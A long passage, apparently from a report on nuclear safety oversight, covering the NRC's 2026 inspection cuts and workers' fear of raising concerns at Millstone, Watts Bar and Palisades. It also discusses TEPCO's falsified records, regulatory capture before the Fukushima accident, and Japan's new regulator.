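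The threshold for a theme in problem resolution is a fixed number, so it becomes harder to reach as inspectors document fewer findings. If the new criteria removed 40 per cent of findings (an invented figure), a plant that used to have 18 in that area would have about 11 and fall below the threshold. King's paper acknowledged that a drop in green findings could affect cross-cutting issues, and it recorded a formal staff objection to the new criteria. The objection is not public, but the paper's signature sheet shows that it came from Region III, the office responsible for Davis-Besse.

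### The evidence for inspecting less

The case for the cuts rests on 25 years of improvement. The staff counted "precursors", meaning events or faults that raised the chance of an accident above a set level, and found about 60 per cent fewer a year than in 2000. Since 2020 there have been roughly half as many scrams a year as in the first five years of the process, despite a slight recent rise. The average yearly number of findings worse than green has been 70 per cent lower since 2015 than before. Thirteen reactors closed in this period and four started or restarted, but the staff got essentially the same results per reactor.

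The counts of precursors and scrams are better evidence than the fall in findings, because they depend little on how hard inspectors look. King's paper attributes part of the fall in findings to new thresholds for security and much of the rest to plant modifications that made any given failure less dangerous. None of these figures can show how the plants would have performed with fewer inspections, because the inspections continued throughout. The staff conceded that they could not calculate how many hours effective oversight needs.

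Crowell also disputed the staff's account of how inspection hours had changed. King had pointed out that hours had fallen only 7 per cent since 2000, from 2,165 to 2,012, while performance had improved much more. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Crowell replied that hours had first risen to nearly 2,400 between 2007 and 2012 and had fallen since, so the NRC had already reduced inspections once as plants improved.

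The staff had a more specific argument about the problem-resolution team. Over ten years, inspections under that procedure had produced 972 findings, more than under any other procedure. Only 12 were white, and all of those were found by resident inspectors and specialists, not the teams, in their daily work or while following up particular problems.

Twelve white findings is a small sample. If the teams had produced a tenth of all findings, and theirs were as likely as any others to be white, there would still be about a 28 per cent chance that none of the 12 came from them. Crowell objected to the measure itself, writing that counting white findings misrepresents the purpose of the inspection. The team's task is to judge whether a plant's system for catching problems works, and if it does, the problems never grow into white findings. Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*,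 made the same point about engineering inspections, which look for equipment that is close to failing and so mostly yield findings of very low significance.

This reasoning is sound, but on its own it would justify any inspection that never finds anything serious. A better test would be whether plants whose programs the teams criticised later had more trouble than the others. The NRC has the reports and later results needed for this comparison, but neither side in the debate cited one.

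The staff acknowledged drawbacks in their own proposal. Without large teams that study a plant's design in depth, inspectors may miss hidden faults. With less inspection, they could also be slower to discover the early causes of declining performance. More freedom in choosing what to inspect could make inspections less consistent across regions, and outsiders who see fewer findings may trust the process less.

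### Who would notice a decline

Wright voted to keep the team because resident inspectors alone would not bring "a fresh perspective" (*Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014*). Davis-Besse supports his view, since the resident inspectors there had grown used to the warning signs. Weaver accepted that better performance warranted less oversight, but also wanted to keep the team because every cornerstone depends on a plant's ability to find and fix its problems (*Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*).

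Marzano was more worried about the combined effect of the changes. He wrote that fewer findings, cruder tags and no team could hide the first signs of a declining safety culture and make a proactive process reactive. The commissioners addressed one of these concerns by keeping a smaller team. Crowell recalled a lesson of Three Mile Island, that the NRC had been too preoccupied with licensing new plants to pay enough attention to those already running. Under the March 2026 decision, staff must prepare regional inspectors for licensing work.

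The NRC plans to assess the effects by December 2028, and the staff may restore inspections if they observe a significant decline in safety. After the assessment, the staff will also review the agency's agreement with INPO. Marzano requested this review because the changes leave more of the fault-finding to the companies. He had also asked for a second assessment in December 2029, once every plant had completed a full three-year cycle. The commissioners' memorandum sets no such date, so the NRC may judge the new system before some plants have had their first visit from a two-person team.

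## Workers afraid to raise concerns at Millstone, Watts Bar and Palisades

The cut in routine inspections in 2026 leaves the NRC more dependent on plant workers to report problems. Workers will do this only if they believe they won't lose their jobs or standing for speaking up. At Millstone in Connecticut in the 1990s, Watts Bar in Tennessee from 2016 and Palisades in Michigan in 2026, some workers did not believe this.

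### Fear, retaliation and the law

In a safety-conscious work environment, employees feel free to raise safety concerns with their own management or the NRC without fear of retaliation. The definition in the NRC's *Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup* (2011), the procedure its inspectors use when they suspect that workers are afraid, also requires the employer to review concerns promptly, give them the right priority, resolve them and report back. A plant that doesn't respond to concerns therefore falls short, even if its workers aren't afraid to raise them. The requirement matters because a mechanic whose last three reports went unanswered may stop writing them, though nobody has threatened her.

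A safety conscious work environment is a narrower concept than safety culture. ISHN's *Defining a safety conscious work environment*, a trade press article, notes that the NRC described it in 2004 as one attribute of safety culture and later made it one of the traits in its policy statement. At Davis-Besse, most employees felt able to raise problems but managers failed to resolve them, which shows why the two concepts should be kept separate.

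The opposite of a safety-conscious work environment is a chilled one, which the 2011 procedure defines as one where employees perceive that someone is suppressing or discouraging safety concerns. A single event, conversation, decision or change of policy can be enough to create that perception, even if nobody has been punished. If a mechanic loses her job a month after reporting a leak, her colleagues may conclude that she was fired for reporting it, even if there was another reason.

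The law addresses retaliation, which is a narrower problem than workers' fear of speaking up. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act and a matching NRC regulation forbid nuclear employers to punish workers for raising safety concerns. A worker who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the employer to reinstate her and pay her lost wages. The NRC cannot reinstate her, but it can fine the company or bar the manager responsible from nuclear work.

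These remedies protect the mechanic who lost her job, if she can show that her report contributed to the decision. They don't apply to her colleague, who saw what happened and decided not to report the next leak, because nobody has punished the colleague and there is no violation to investigate. The NRC usually responds to this second problem by sending the company a letter, also called a chilling effect letter, in which it tells the company that it has a chilled work environment and asks what the company will do about it.

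Workers may go straight to the NRC, but the agency prefers that they raise concerns with their employer first because, according to ISHN, the employer is best placed to act quickly. That advice is reasonable at a plant where workers trust their managers, but workers who don't may take their concerns only to the NRC.

### Three reactors shut at Millstone

Northeast Utilities operated three reactors at Millstone, on the Connecticut coast. In 1992 George Galatis, a senior engineer, noticed that crews at Unit 1 routinely moved all the fuel from the reactor into the storage pool when they refuelled. The plant's safety analysis assumed they would normally move only about a third. Nobody had shown that the pool's cooling system could handle the extra heat if something went wrong. The crews also started moving the fuel sooner after shutdown than the rules allowed.

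Galatis argued his case inside the company for well over a year before he took it to the NRC. He said he had faced hostility and harassment. The NRC's staff had known about the fuel movements for years without treating them as a violation, so Galatis was in effect reporting the regulator's mistake as well as the company's.

The NRC had already fined the company $100,000 in 1993 over its treatment of Paul Blanch, an engineer who had reported a fault in safety instruments. The fine was small for a company of that size, and it did not convince workers that reporting was safe.

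In January 1996 the NRC put Millstone on its watch list of troubled plants, and in March Time magazine put Galatis on its cover. By the end of that month all three reactors were shut down. Engineers who compared the plant with its licence documents found many more discrepancies, and the NRC ruled that no unit could restart without a vote of its commissioners. Later that year, an NRC review team concluded that Millstone's managers had been intolerant of dissent for years. The team also criticised how the NRC itself had handled workers' complaints.

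On 24 October 1996 the NRC ordered the company to draw up a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and to pay for an independent organisation to oversee it. The company hired Little Harbor Consultants, who interviewed workers and reported their findings at public meetings. The company set itself four tests for recovery:

- Employees were willing to raise concerns.
- Line managers resolved the concerns effectively.
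- The employee concerns program worked for people who did not want to go to their managers.
- Senior managers recognised departments where there was still trouble and dealt with them.

The fourth test is the most demanding because managers have to look for the exceptions, and good results across the rest of the site are not enough to meet it.

Unit 3 restarted in July 1998 and Unit 2 in May 1999, but Unit 1 never ran again. In December 1997 the NRC had fined the company $2.1 million, a record until Davis-Besse, for many violations. As at Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse, the lost output and the repairs cost far more than the fine. Millstone's recovery is hard to credit to any one measure, because the company had replaced its senior nuclear managers, outsiders were watching it closely, and it could not earn money from the reactors until the NRC was satisfied. A company that receives only a letter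 is under much less pressure.

### The policy of May 1996

On 14 May 1996, while all three Millstone reactors were shut, the NRC published a policy statement on nuclear workers' freedom to raise safety concerns. The NRC asked every licensee to establish a safety-conscious work environment and said that licensees are also responsible for how their contractors treat workers. Like the 2011 safety culture policy, the statement set out expectations but created no new legal duty.

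Work on the policy began before the Millstone shutdown. The NRC started reviewing its protection of whistleblowers in 1993, after complaints from workers in the industry, including Blanch. Its review team recommended a policy statement in early 1994, and the agency published a draft a year later. Earlier retaliation at Northeast Utilities therefore helped bring the policy about, while the events of 1996 mainly made it more urgent and gave it an early test. Five months after asking the whole industry to look after its working environment, the NRC issued a binding order requiring Northeast Utilities to do so.

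### The control room at Watts Bar

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, runs the Watts Bar plant. On 23 March 2016 the NRC sent TVA a chilled work environment letter about the operations department, whose members control the reactors. Operators had told inspectors that they feared retaliation if they raised safety concerns through some of the available channels. They also believed that managers outside the control room had too much influence over decisions that operators were supposed to make.

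Fear among workers is more dangerous at a nuclear plant than in most workplaces, because safety depends on licensed operators using their authority to stop a startup or shut down a reactor. An operator who expects to be punished for using that authority does not have it in practice.

The NRC's concerns included a startup of Unit 1 in November 2015. The system that normally removes excess water from the reactor coolant was out of service, but the crew went ahead using another system. The water level in the pressurizer then rose out of control for a time. The NRC later concluded that TVA broke its own procedures and that some of its staff gave inspectors incomplete or inaccurate accounts of what happened.

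In July 2017 TVA accepted a confirmatory order, a legally binding agreement with the NRC, that committed it to improve the working environment at all its nuclear plants. In late 2020, more than four years after the letter, the NRC proposed a fine of about $900,000 for breaches of procedure in the startup and for the misleading accounts. The NRC had no rule under which it could fine TVA for the operators' fear itself.

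### How inspectors look for fear

Procedure 93100, which the NRC introduced in 2011, sets out how inspectors should investigate a suspected chilled environment. They begin with records from the last 18 months, including corrective action reports, employee concerns program files, and allegations (the NRC's term for unproven claims of wrongdoing that reach the agency). Inspectors look for complaints like the one that prompted the visit and for conditions that might make people reluctant to speak up, such as heavy overtime, schedule pressure, postponed repairs or a supervisor who discourages questions.

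They may also watch supervisors and workers together, for example at a briefing before a job or in a committee that reviews problem reports. Then they talk individually to the people involved in the original concern, a few randomly chosen colleagues, a few people from other groups, the managers above them, and the head of the employee concerns program.

If more than one or two workers seem afraid to raise concerns, inspectors can hold focus groups of 8 to 12 randomly chosen members of one work group. They meet supervisors separately. The NRC considers 10 to 20 per cent of each work group a sufficient sample, and it wants inspectors to cover at least operations, maintenance, engineering, emergency planning and security.

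Inspectors mostly ask about incidents, such as whether anyone got a negative response after filing a report, or whether anything in the last 18 months could have discouraged people from raising a concern. They also ask how confident people are that the employee concerns program would protect their identity. Questions about incidents are easier for a frightened worker to answer than "Are you afraid to raise concerns?" because the worker can describe what happened to a colleague without admitting to being afraid.

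Finally, inspectors compare the sources. If a worker describes a complaint that is also in the employee concerns files, they check what the company did about it. If a recent company survey gave good results, they check whether the interviews are consistent with them. For each problem they record which concerns people hesitate to raise, which channels they avoid, which groups are affected and for how long, and whose behaviour caused it. A single score would not show, for example, that a group is willing to file routine equipment reports but not to complain about a manager.

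The procedure budgets only 60 to 80 hours for all this. It doesn't specify how many people, or what share of a group, must be afraid for a work environment to count as chilled, so inspectors have to judge this themselves. They write their report so that readers can't identify who said what, which protects the witnesses but makes it hard for the company and the public to check the evidence.

An NRC working group wanted to extend the procedure to every aspect of safety culture, so that the agency could press for changes before a plant's performance put it in the third column of the Action Matrix. A marked-up revision, the NRC's *Safety Culture/Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup* (2021), would do this. Inspectors would also pick focus group members from the plant's organisation charts, so that the company could not send its most contented employees, and could stop interviewing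 once further conversations added nothing new. A typical team would be three people on site for up to a week.

### Two departments at Palisades

Palisades is an 805-megawatt reactor on Lake Michigan that its former owner closed in May 2022. Holtec International took it over to dismantle it but then decided to restart it. According to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026), it is set to be the first American reactor to return to service after closing for decommissioning.

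An NRC team of three, including the manager of the agency's safety culture program, inspected Palisades under procedure 93100 from 20 July to 3 September 2026, partly because of information from routine inspections. The NRC reported the results in *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), a letter of 13 October to Fadi Diya, Holtec's chief nuclear officer.

Most people at the plant felt free to raise nuclear safety concerns. But the team found a chilled work environment in two departments, supply chain and quality assurance, where employees hesitated to use every available channel for fear of retaliation. Plant leaders could have noticed the problem earlier from the corrective action program, the employee concerns program and other sources. The steps they had taken by the time of the inspection had not fixed it.

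The inspectors identified no violation of NRC requirements. This does not contradict the finding of a chilled environment, since the finding concerns employees' willingness to speak and does not require proof that anyone retaliated. It does limit what the NRC can demand, and the letter consists of requests. The agency asked Holtec to:

- tell the workforce about the letter;
- have an independent organisation with experience of such work evaluate the environment for raising concerns, covering enough people from enough parts of the plant to support its conclusions;
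- send a plan for the evaluation within 30 days, and meet the NRC about two weeks later;
- explain in the plan how it would assure acceptable performance in the meantime, and how the evaluators would be independent of the affected departments;
- say how it would check for the same problem elsewhere at the plant, measure whether its remedies worked, and address the effectiveness of the corrective action and employee concerns programs.

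The requirement to look beyond the two departments is sensible, because the inspectors had spoken to only some of the workforce. The request to measure the remedies is harder to satisfy. Holtec could easily count attendance at a training course, but that would not show whether a buyer in the supply chain department now dared to reject a part.

The NRC said it remained confident that the problem would not adversely affect the restart. It pointed to other protections, including independent verification of work, oversight by supervisors and cooperation between departments. It had also found that staff throughout the plant followed procedures and understood the need to stop and ask when unsure.

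This reasoning is weaker than it looks. Supply chain staff buy parts and help make sure the plant receives what it ordered. Quality assurance staff check other people's work, and their usefulness depends on whether they will report what they find, so fear among them could weaken several of the plant's protections at once. They are normally part of a plant's independent verification, so it is odd to rely on that verification to make up for their silence. Supervisors are not an obvious safeguard, since they may be the people employees are afraid of. The NRC may have had checks by other people in mind, but it did not identify them in the letter.

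The letter also leaves Holtec to find the causes of the fear. One possible cause is pressure to finish the restart. From August 2025 the NRC repeatedly let Palisades use the looser limits on working hours that normally apply during refuelling shutdowns, and under procedure 93100 inspectors are supposed to look for heavy overtime, among other conditions. But there is no public evidence that overtime was the problem in these two departments.

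In September Holtec had to stop loading fuel when one assembly tilted inside the reactor. *Plan OK'd to Move Tilted Nuclear Fuel Assembly* (gHale, 2026) reported that the NRC sent the letter in the same week that it approved a plan to move the assembly. Nothing suggests that fear of raising concerns caused the mishap, but *Palisades recovers damaged nuclear fuel assembly, but critics of restart escalate concerns* (Combs, 2026) reported growing criticism of the restart after the two events.

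Holtec's plan was due by 12 November. The NRC said it would make the response public, but none seems to have appeared by early December. The restart continued, and by 30 November, according to World Nuclear News, workers had loaded all 204 fuel assemblies into the reactor and bolted its head into place. Holtec still had to finish some work, test the safety systems and heat up the reactor before it could start a chain reaction. Diya said the company's focus "remains firmly on safety, operational excellence, and disciplined execution".

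### How an average hides a frightened department

In an invented example, a plant has 600 workers, 35 of them in supply chain and quality assurance. Only 30 per cent of those 35 say they feel free to raise concerns, compared with 95 per cent of the other workers. The figure for the whole site is still 91 per cent, which would please most managers.

Surveying only a sample of workers makes the problem harder to see. INPO's 2010 survey received an average of 46 replies per site. With 46 replies from this plant, probably fewer than three would come from the two departments. Even at a plant with no frightened department, where 95 per cent of all workers felt free to speak, a sample of that size would score about 91 per cent or lower roughly one time in five by chance.

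Comparing departments solves much of this, but small departments need larger samples. Under the NRC's guideline of 10 to 20 per cent, inspectors would talk to two to four people in a department of 20. If half the department is afraid, there is about a 24 per cent chance that two people chosen at random are both unafraid, and about a 4 per cent chance that four people all are. Even if the sample includes frightened people, inspectors will learn of the fear only if those people are willing to talk about it. A focus group of 8 to 12 would cover about half the department, though some people will say less in front of colleagues.

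Publishing survey results for small departments can also expose the people who responded. If a survey shows that three of the five people in an office distrust their supervisor, the supervisor can probably guess who they are. Companies often withhold results for small groups for this reason, which protects the respondents but hides the places where one manager can do the most harm. An outside evaluator can avoid both problems by reading the individual answers and giving the company only a summary, provided that the workers trust the evaluator.

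### What a low number of reports means

A department may report few problems because it has few, or because its people are afraid to report them, have concluded that reporting is useless, or don't recognise problems when they see them. The number of reports alone is not enough to distinguish these causes.

An independent check can help tell these apart. Suppose the maintenance and purchasing departments each filed 40 problem reports last year. Auditors who have not seen the reports then examine both departments and find 20 faults in each. The corrective action program already included 16 of the 20 faults in maintenance but only 4 of the 20 in purchasing. This suggests that maintenance staff report about 80 per cent of their problems and purchasing staff about 20 per cent. Forty reports would then represent about 50 problems in maintenance (40 divided by 0.8) and about 200 in purchasing (40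 divided by 0.2).

Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from the share of marked fish in a second catch. It assumes that auditors are as likely to find an unreported fault as a reported one. In practice, both auditors and staff notice the obvious faults first, so the estimate will tend to make a department look more open than it is. It also cannot show why people did not report a fault, so inspectors still have to ask them. At Davis-Besse, cleaning air coolers that repeatedly clogged became routine maintenance, and staff who see a problem as routine have no reason to report it, even though they have no reason to be afraid of doing so.

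Procedure 93100 treats a rise in allegations to the NRC as a possible sign that the climate is getting worse, and INPO's 2010 survey gives this some support. But publicity can also raise the number. Once Holtec has told its employees about the NRC's letter, as the agency asked, more of them may contact the NRC simply because they know it is listening. Reports inside the plant should rise too if the remedies work, because people will start to mention problems they had kept to themselves. A manager whose bonus depends on keeping reports down would then have a reason to undo the improvement.

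The comparison with auditors works only if the auditors are willing to write down what they find. At most plants, quality assurance staff do much of the auditing. If they are afraid, both lists will be short, and the plant may look much like one with nothing to report. At Palisades, the evaluators themselves would therefore have to examine the two departments' work, or bring in auditors from another company.

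## Fukushima and the safety culture of a regulator

At Peach Bottom, Millstone and Palisades, the NRC eventually stepped in. Before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan's regulator had much the same warnings as the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and did as little about them. An assessor who examined only TEPCO's safety culture would have missed the regulator's part in the problem.

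### The records TEPCO falsified

On 29 August 2002 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated Japan's power reactors, disclosed 29 cases of suspect inspection and repair records at TEPCO. Modern Power Systems reported that the cases involved eight reactors at three plants and that most concerned cracks in the shroud, a steel cylinder around the core. According to a list of cases TEPCO published, staff at one reactor found cracks in a pipe in September 1996 but told the government they had found them in November, and staff at another reported only the cracks that nearly encircled the shroud.

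TEPCO decided that 16 of the cases were "inappropriate" but that none had made a plant unsafe. In its report, which Modern Power Systems summarised, the company explained that maintenance staff had followed precedent even when they thought it wrong. Their main concern was to finish inspections and restart on schedule.

The government had known of the irregularities for two years, since a whistleblower at a firm that worked for TEPCO reported them in mid-2000. Officials took no public action while they and the company tried to reconcile the records with the real state of the reactors. More seriously, investigators later found that staff had manipulated airtightness checks on Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi in 1991 and 1992, and NISA planned to close the reactor for a year, the longest suspension ever for a commercial reactor, according to the news story *Tepco reactor faces one-year suspension*.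 TEPCO also had to stop other reactors for re-inspection. By the summer of 2003 its region was critically short of electricity, according to Hanaoka's *Social acceptance of nuclear power generation*.

TEPCO's top executives resigned, and the company promised more openness, stronger internal checks and a reformed corporate culture. In January 2007 it admitted nearly 200 falsifications between 1977 and 2002, according to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants*. That could mean people had become more willing to disclose old misconduct, or that the first investigation had missed most of it. Ten days before the tsunami, TEPCO told NISA that it had failed to inspect 33 pieces of equipment at Fukushima Daiichi and that inspectors had faked records. This admission is harder to reconcile with the company's promises. Eco-Business' *Power company failed to maintain safety checks* reported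 that nobody had examined one power board for 11 years, a period that covers the whole reform.

### The accident

A magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011 and cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the grid. Three of its six reactors were running. They shut down automatically, and the emergency diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later a tsunami reached about 14 metres above sea level and flooded the site, which stood at 10 metres. The water wrecked generators, seawater pumps and electrical panels. Units 1 and 2 also lost the battery power that ran their instruments and valves, and Unit 3 lost it two days later.

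By chance, operators at Unit 1 had closed a valve in a backup cooling system just before the power failed, which made the accident worse. IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) recounts that they were following procedures meant to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly. Without power, they could not tell which valves were open, and about three hours passed before they first tried to restart the system. According to TEPCO's later analysis, fuel damage had begun before seven that evening. Fuel damage followed at Unit 3 and then Unit 2 over the next three days. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel blew apart three reactor buildings, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The IAEA found no early health effects from radiation among workers or the public.

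The flood defeated the first three levels of defence in depth at once, because the equipment at all three lacked protection against so much water. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 survived, and the fuel in Units 5 and 6 was undamaged.

### Who knew about the tsunami risk

TEPCO designed the plant in the 1960s mainly around historical records of earthquakes and tsunamis. The warnings below come from accounts by the IAEA and by the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), which the Japanese parliament appointed.

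| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Water from a corroded pipe got into the emergency power room at Unit 1 | Generators and switchgear stayed in the basement |
| 2006 | TEPCO and NISA recognised that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all power | NISA gave no specific instructions |
| 2007–2009 | A trial calculation by TEPCO gave a tsunami of about 15 metres | TEPCO asked for a review of the method and added no protection meanwhile |
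| 2009 | A calculation by the industry's usual method gave 6.1 metres | TEPCO raised the motors of some cooling pumps |
| June 2009 | Deadline for rechecking the plant against new earthquake guidelines | TEPCO moved its own deadline to January 2016 |

The two height estimates differed because they assumed different earthquakes. The usual method, which the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had drawn up in 2002, relied heavily on past tsunamis. In the same year, a government research body proposed that large earthquakes could also occur along parts of the offshore trench with no record of them. Following that proposal, TEPCO's trial calculation assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima and produced a height close to that of the 2011 tsunami.

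Experts had some reason to doubt the higher estimate. According to the IAEA, Japanese scientists did not think a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Fukushima was credible, and TEPCO and NISA both wanted further study. But TEPCO could have made the generator rooms watertight in the meantime. The IAEA concluded that an operator faced with a higher estimate should take interim measures while experts check it. NISA let the plant run while it waited for better evidence, as the NRC had done at Davis-Besse in 2001.

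Japanese courts have disagreed about how much the warnings obliged TEPCO to do. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court held that four former executives' inaction for more than two years was a major cause of the accident. It thought watertight protection would have taken about two years, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). The court ordered them to pay 13 trillion yen, about $90 billion. The Tokyo High Court overturned the ruling in June 2025 because it found that nobody could have foreseen so large a tsunami, as JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reported. The shareholders who had sued planned to appeal. In a separate criminal case, judges who doubted that the 2002 earthquake assessment was reliable acquitted former executives, and the Supreme Court confirmed the acquittals, according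 to CNIC's *News Watch*.

The company may have given the risk too little attention even if the tsunami was unforeseeable in law. Suppose a director in 2009 had thought the 15-metre estimate was probably wrong and put the chance of such a flood at only 1 in 1,000 a year. With a potential loss of 13 trillion yen, the average cost would still have been 13 billion yen a year (about $90 million), enough to pay for many watertight doors.

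### Why neither acted

The parliamentary commission called the accident "clearly 'manmade'" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Its best evidence concerns station blackout, the loss of all mains and generator power. NISA told operators that they did not need to consider a blackout, then asked them to write the report explaining why. The commission had to use parliament's legal powers to get this information from NISA.

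The commission also described what TEPCO and NISA each stood to lose from new rules. TEPCO expected them to interrupt production and weaken its position in lawsuits. At its central risk meetings, it discussed public distrust and lower output but never a severe accident, which it left to the department running the plants. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. NISA and TEPCO had both assured the public that the plants were safe, so if NISA had demanded a higher sea wall, opponents could have asked a court why the reactors were running without one. The commission called this "regulatory capture", in which a regulator stops overseeing an industry and protects it instead.

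The IAEA's 2015 report put more weight on belief. Its director general, Yukiya Amano, wrote that people in Japan widely assumed their plants were so safe that an accident on this scale was "simply unthinkable". Operators accepted this assumption, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it. The IAEA distinguishes three levels of culture: visible behaviour, the values people profess, and basic assumptions, which are so familiar that nobody discusses them. It considered the failure to re-examine the assumption a deficiency in safety culture, and one that NISA shared. Officials sometimes left regulations out of date or avoided complex emergency drills for fear the public would conclude that the plants were unsafe.

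NISA also had legal handicaps. The law fixed the type and frequency of inspections, and inspectors did not have free access to the plants.

The two explanations are hard to reconcile. If TEPCO and NISA had discussed a total loss of power since 2006, the danger was not unthinkable to them. But people can have a calculation on file without believing it, and these people had strong reasons not to examine it closely. The interests the commission described probably helped the assumption persist. A reformer would need to address both the interests and the assumption, since moving the regulator to another ministry does not change what its engineers believe, and outside experts who challenge those beliefs achieve little if the regulator's interests keep it from listening.

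An IAEA review team visited in 2007 and told NISA to develop its approach to accidents worse than the plants' designers had assumed, but NISA took no further action. The team also concluded that NISA's decisions were effectively independent of the agency promoting nuclear energy. Five years later the parliamentary commission, which had the power to demand documents, called the regulators' independence "a mockery". Visiting peers may be poor judges of a regulator's independence when both the regulator and the promoting agency want their relationship to look healthy.

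### "Made in Japan"

The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote in the preface to the English edition that the disaster was "Made in Japan". He traced its fundamental causes to conventions of Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience" and a reluctance to question authority, and added that other Japanese in the same positions might well have produced the same result. The passage was missing from his Japanese preface, according to the Associated Press' *AP Interview*, but Kurokawa said he had made similar points elsewhere in the Japanese text. Tatsujiro Suzuki, vice chairman of the government's Atomic Energy Commission, complained that the panel was presenting itself differently at home and abroad.

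In *Stop blaming Fukushima on Japan's culture*, the political scientist Gerald Curtis (2012) called blaming the accident on Japanese culture "the ultimate cop-out", because if culture explains what people did, nobody has to take responsibility. He pointed to Masao Yoshida, the plant manager, who disobeyed orders not to cool the reactors with seawater. Curtis also asked how a nation of reflexively obedient people could have produced a report so critical of authority.

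David Slater (2012), in *Re*, a reply on an academic mailing list, thought Curtis had confused using culture to explain behavior with using it to excuse that behavior morally. The distinction is sound, because one can explain why managers deferred to one another and still hold them responsible. But Kurokawa had invited the confusion by writing in the same preface that the goal was not to lay blame.

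National culture is also a weak explanation for the regulator's lack of independence, since the Soviet nuclear regulator had lacked it too. The commission's main conclusions, about a regulator tied to the industry's interests, do not depend on the preface. Other Japanese people had also been in the same position at a plant up the coast.

### Onagawa

The Onagawa plant, about 120 km north of Fukushima Daiichi, was closer to the epicentre, but its owner, Tohoku Electric, shut it down safely. *Nuclear Safety Culture in TEPCO and Tohoku Electric Power Company* (2014) records that IAEA experts who inspected the plant found it "remarkably undamaged". *Onagawa* (Meshkati and Ryu, 2014) contrasts it with what the paper calls a man-made disaster at Fukushima. The Japan Times' *Culture of safety can make or break nuclear power plants* (2014) notes that the two plants had similar reactors and the same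 regulator, and attributes their different outcomes to safety culture.

Much of the difference was the height of the ground. Onagawa stood 14.7 metres above the sea. At Fukushima Daiichi, TEPCO had cut a 35-metre bluff down to 10 metres to make it easier to deliver equipment and pump seawater, according to NucNet's *Safety Culture Protected Japan’s Onagawa Nuclear Station, Researchers Say*. On ground as high as Onagawa's, the water that drowned TEPCO's generators would hardly have covered the site. Design helped as well. The leader of the IAEA team said that the lack of earthquake damage at Onagawa indicated significant margins, though the shaking did no notable damage to safety equipment at Fukushima Daiichi either, as far as the IAEA could tell. (The parliamentary commission thought it might have caused a small leak in Unit 1.)

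Culture may still explain the choice of site. The press report *Why the nuclear plant closest to the epicenter* says that Yanosuke Hirai, a vice president of Tohoku Electric from 1960 to 1975, insisted on higher ground when colleagues thought 39 feet (12 metres) was enough. This is good evidence of Hirai's prudence but weaker evidence of the company's culture, because his colleagues disagreed with him. AIChE's *Profits over Safety Culture at Fukushima, Explains Report* (2015) also praises Tohoku Electric's emergency response, in which headquarters supported the operators minute by minute, but this was much easier at a plant that the sea had not flooded.

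Two further facts complicate the contrast. Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal* reported in 2002 that Tohoku Electric had also concealed cracked piping from regulators, after finding it at Onagawa in 1988. The company had therefore not always been honest with the regulator, even though it chose its site well. And TEPCO's other plant on the same coast, Fukushima Daini, came through the tsunami without a meltdown.

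NISA's weakness explains why the outcome depended so heavily on what an executive had thought in the 1960s, but not why one plant flooded and the other didn't, since NISA oversaw both. A regulator that acted on new estimates could have made TEPCO protect the lower site at any time after 2008.

### The new regulator

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which took over duties previously spread among several bodies. Its 2013 rules require plants to withstand larger earthquakes and tsunamis and to prepare for severe accidents, and operators must now regularly re-evaluate their plants' safety. The commission had asked for more, including a permanent parliamentary committee to supervise the regulator and public minutes of the regulator's meetings with operators.

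The IAEA made only a few amendments to its safety standards. On safety culture, its 2015 report mainly added the lesson that a regulator needs a strong one of its own. INSAG's 2017 scheme of three oversight systems goes further by giving the public a role when industry and regulator make the same mistake.

Tougher rules do not by themselves change how people think about them. Ten years after the accident, an inquiry by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident described "homework style" regulation, in which the regulator sets tasks and treats an operator that completes them as safe. The alternative is to set a goal, such as protecting residents in an accident, and let the operator work out how to meet it. Goal-based rules make it harder to mistake compliance for safety, but they need a regulator that can tell when an operator's answer is self-serving, and NISA could not.

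The NRA has been stricter than NISA. It approved two reactors at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2017, then barred the company from operating there in 2021 because of poor protection against terrorist attack. The ban lasted about two years, according to the blog post *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Power Plant Resumes Commercial Operation* (2026). NISA, by contrast, had not passed on American measures against terrorism that the parliamentary commission believed might have prevented the 2011 accident. Restarting the two reactors would add an estimated 100 billion yen a year to TEPCO's earnings, according to World Nuclear News' *Tepco restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor*. The ban probably cost the company less than 100 billion yen a year, because the provincial governor did not agree to a restart until November 2025.

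Unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa returned to commercial service on 16 April 2026, the first TEPCO reactor to do so since the accident (Jiji Press, *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Plant Restarts Commercial Operations after 14 Yrs*, 2026). By then 15 Japanese reactors were back in service (Dalton, *Japan’s Kashiwazaki Kariwa-6 Resumes Commercial Operation After More Than 14 Years Offline*, 2026). Lawsuits over the accident continue. In September 2026 an Osaka court ordered TEPCO to compensate 103 evacuees but, following a 2022 Supreme Court ruling, did not hold the government responsible (Jiji Press, *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations*, 2026).

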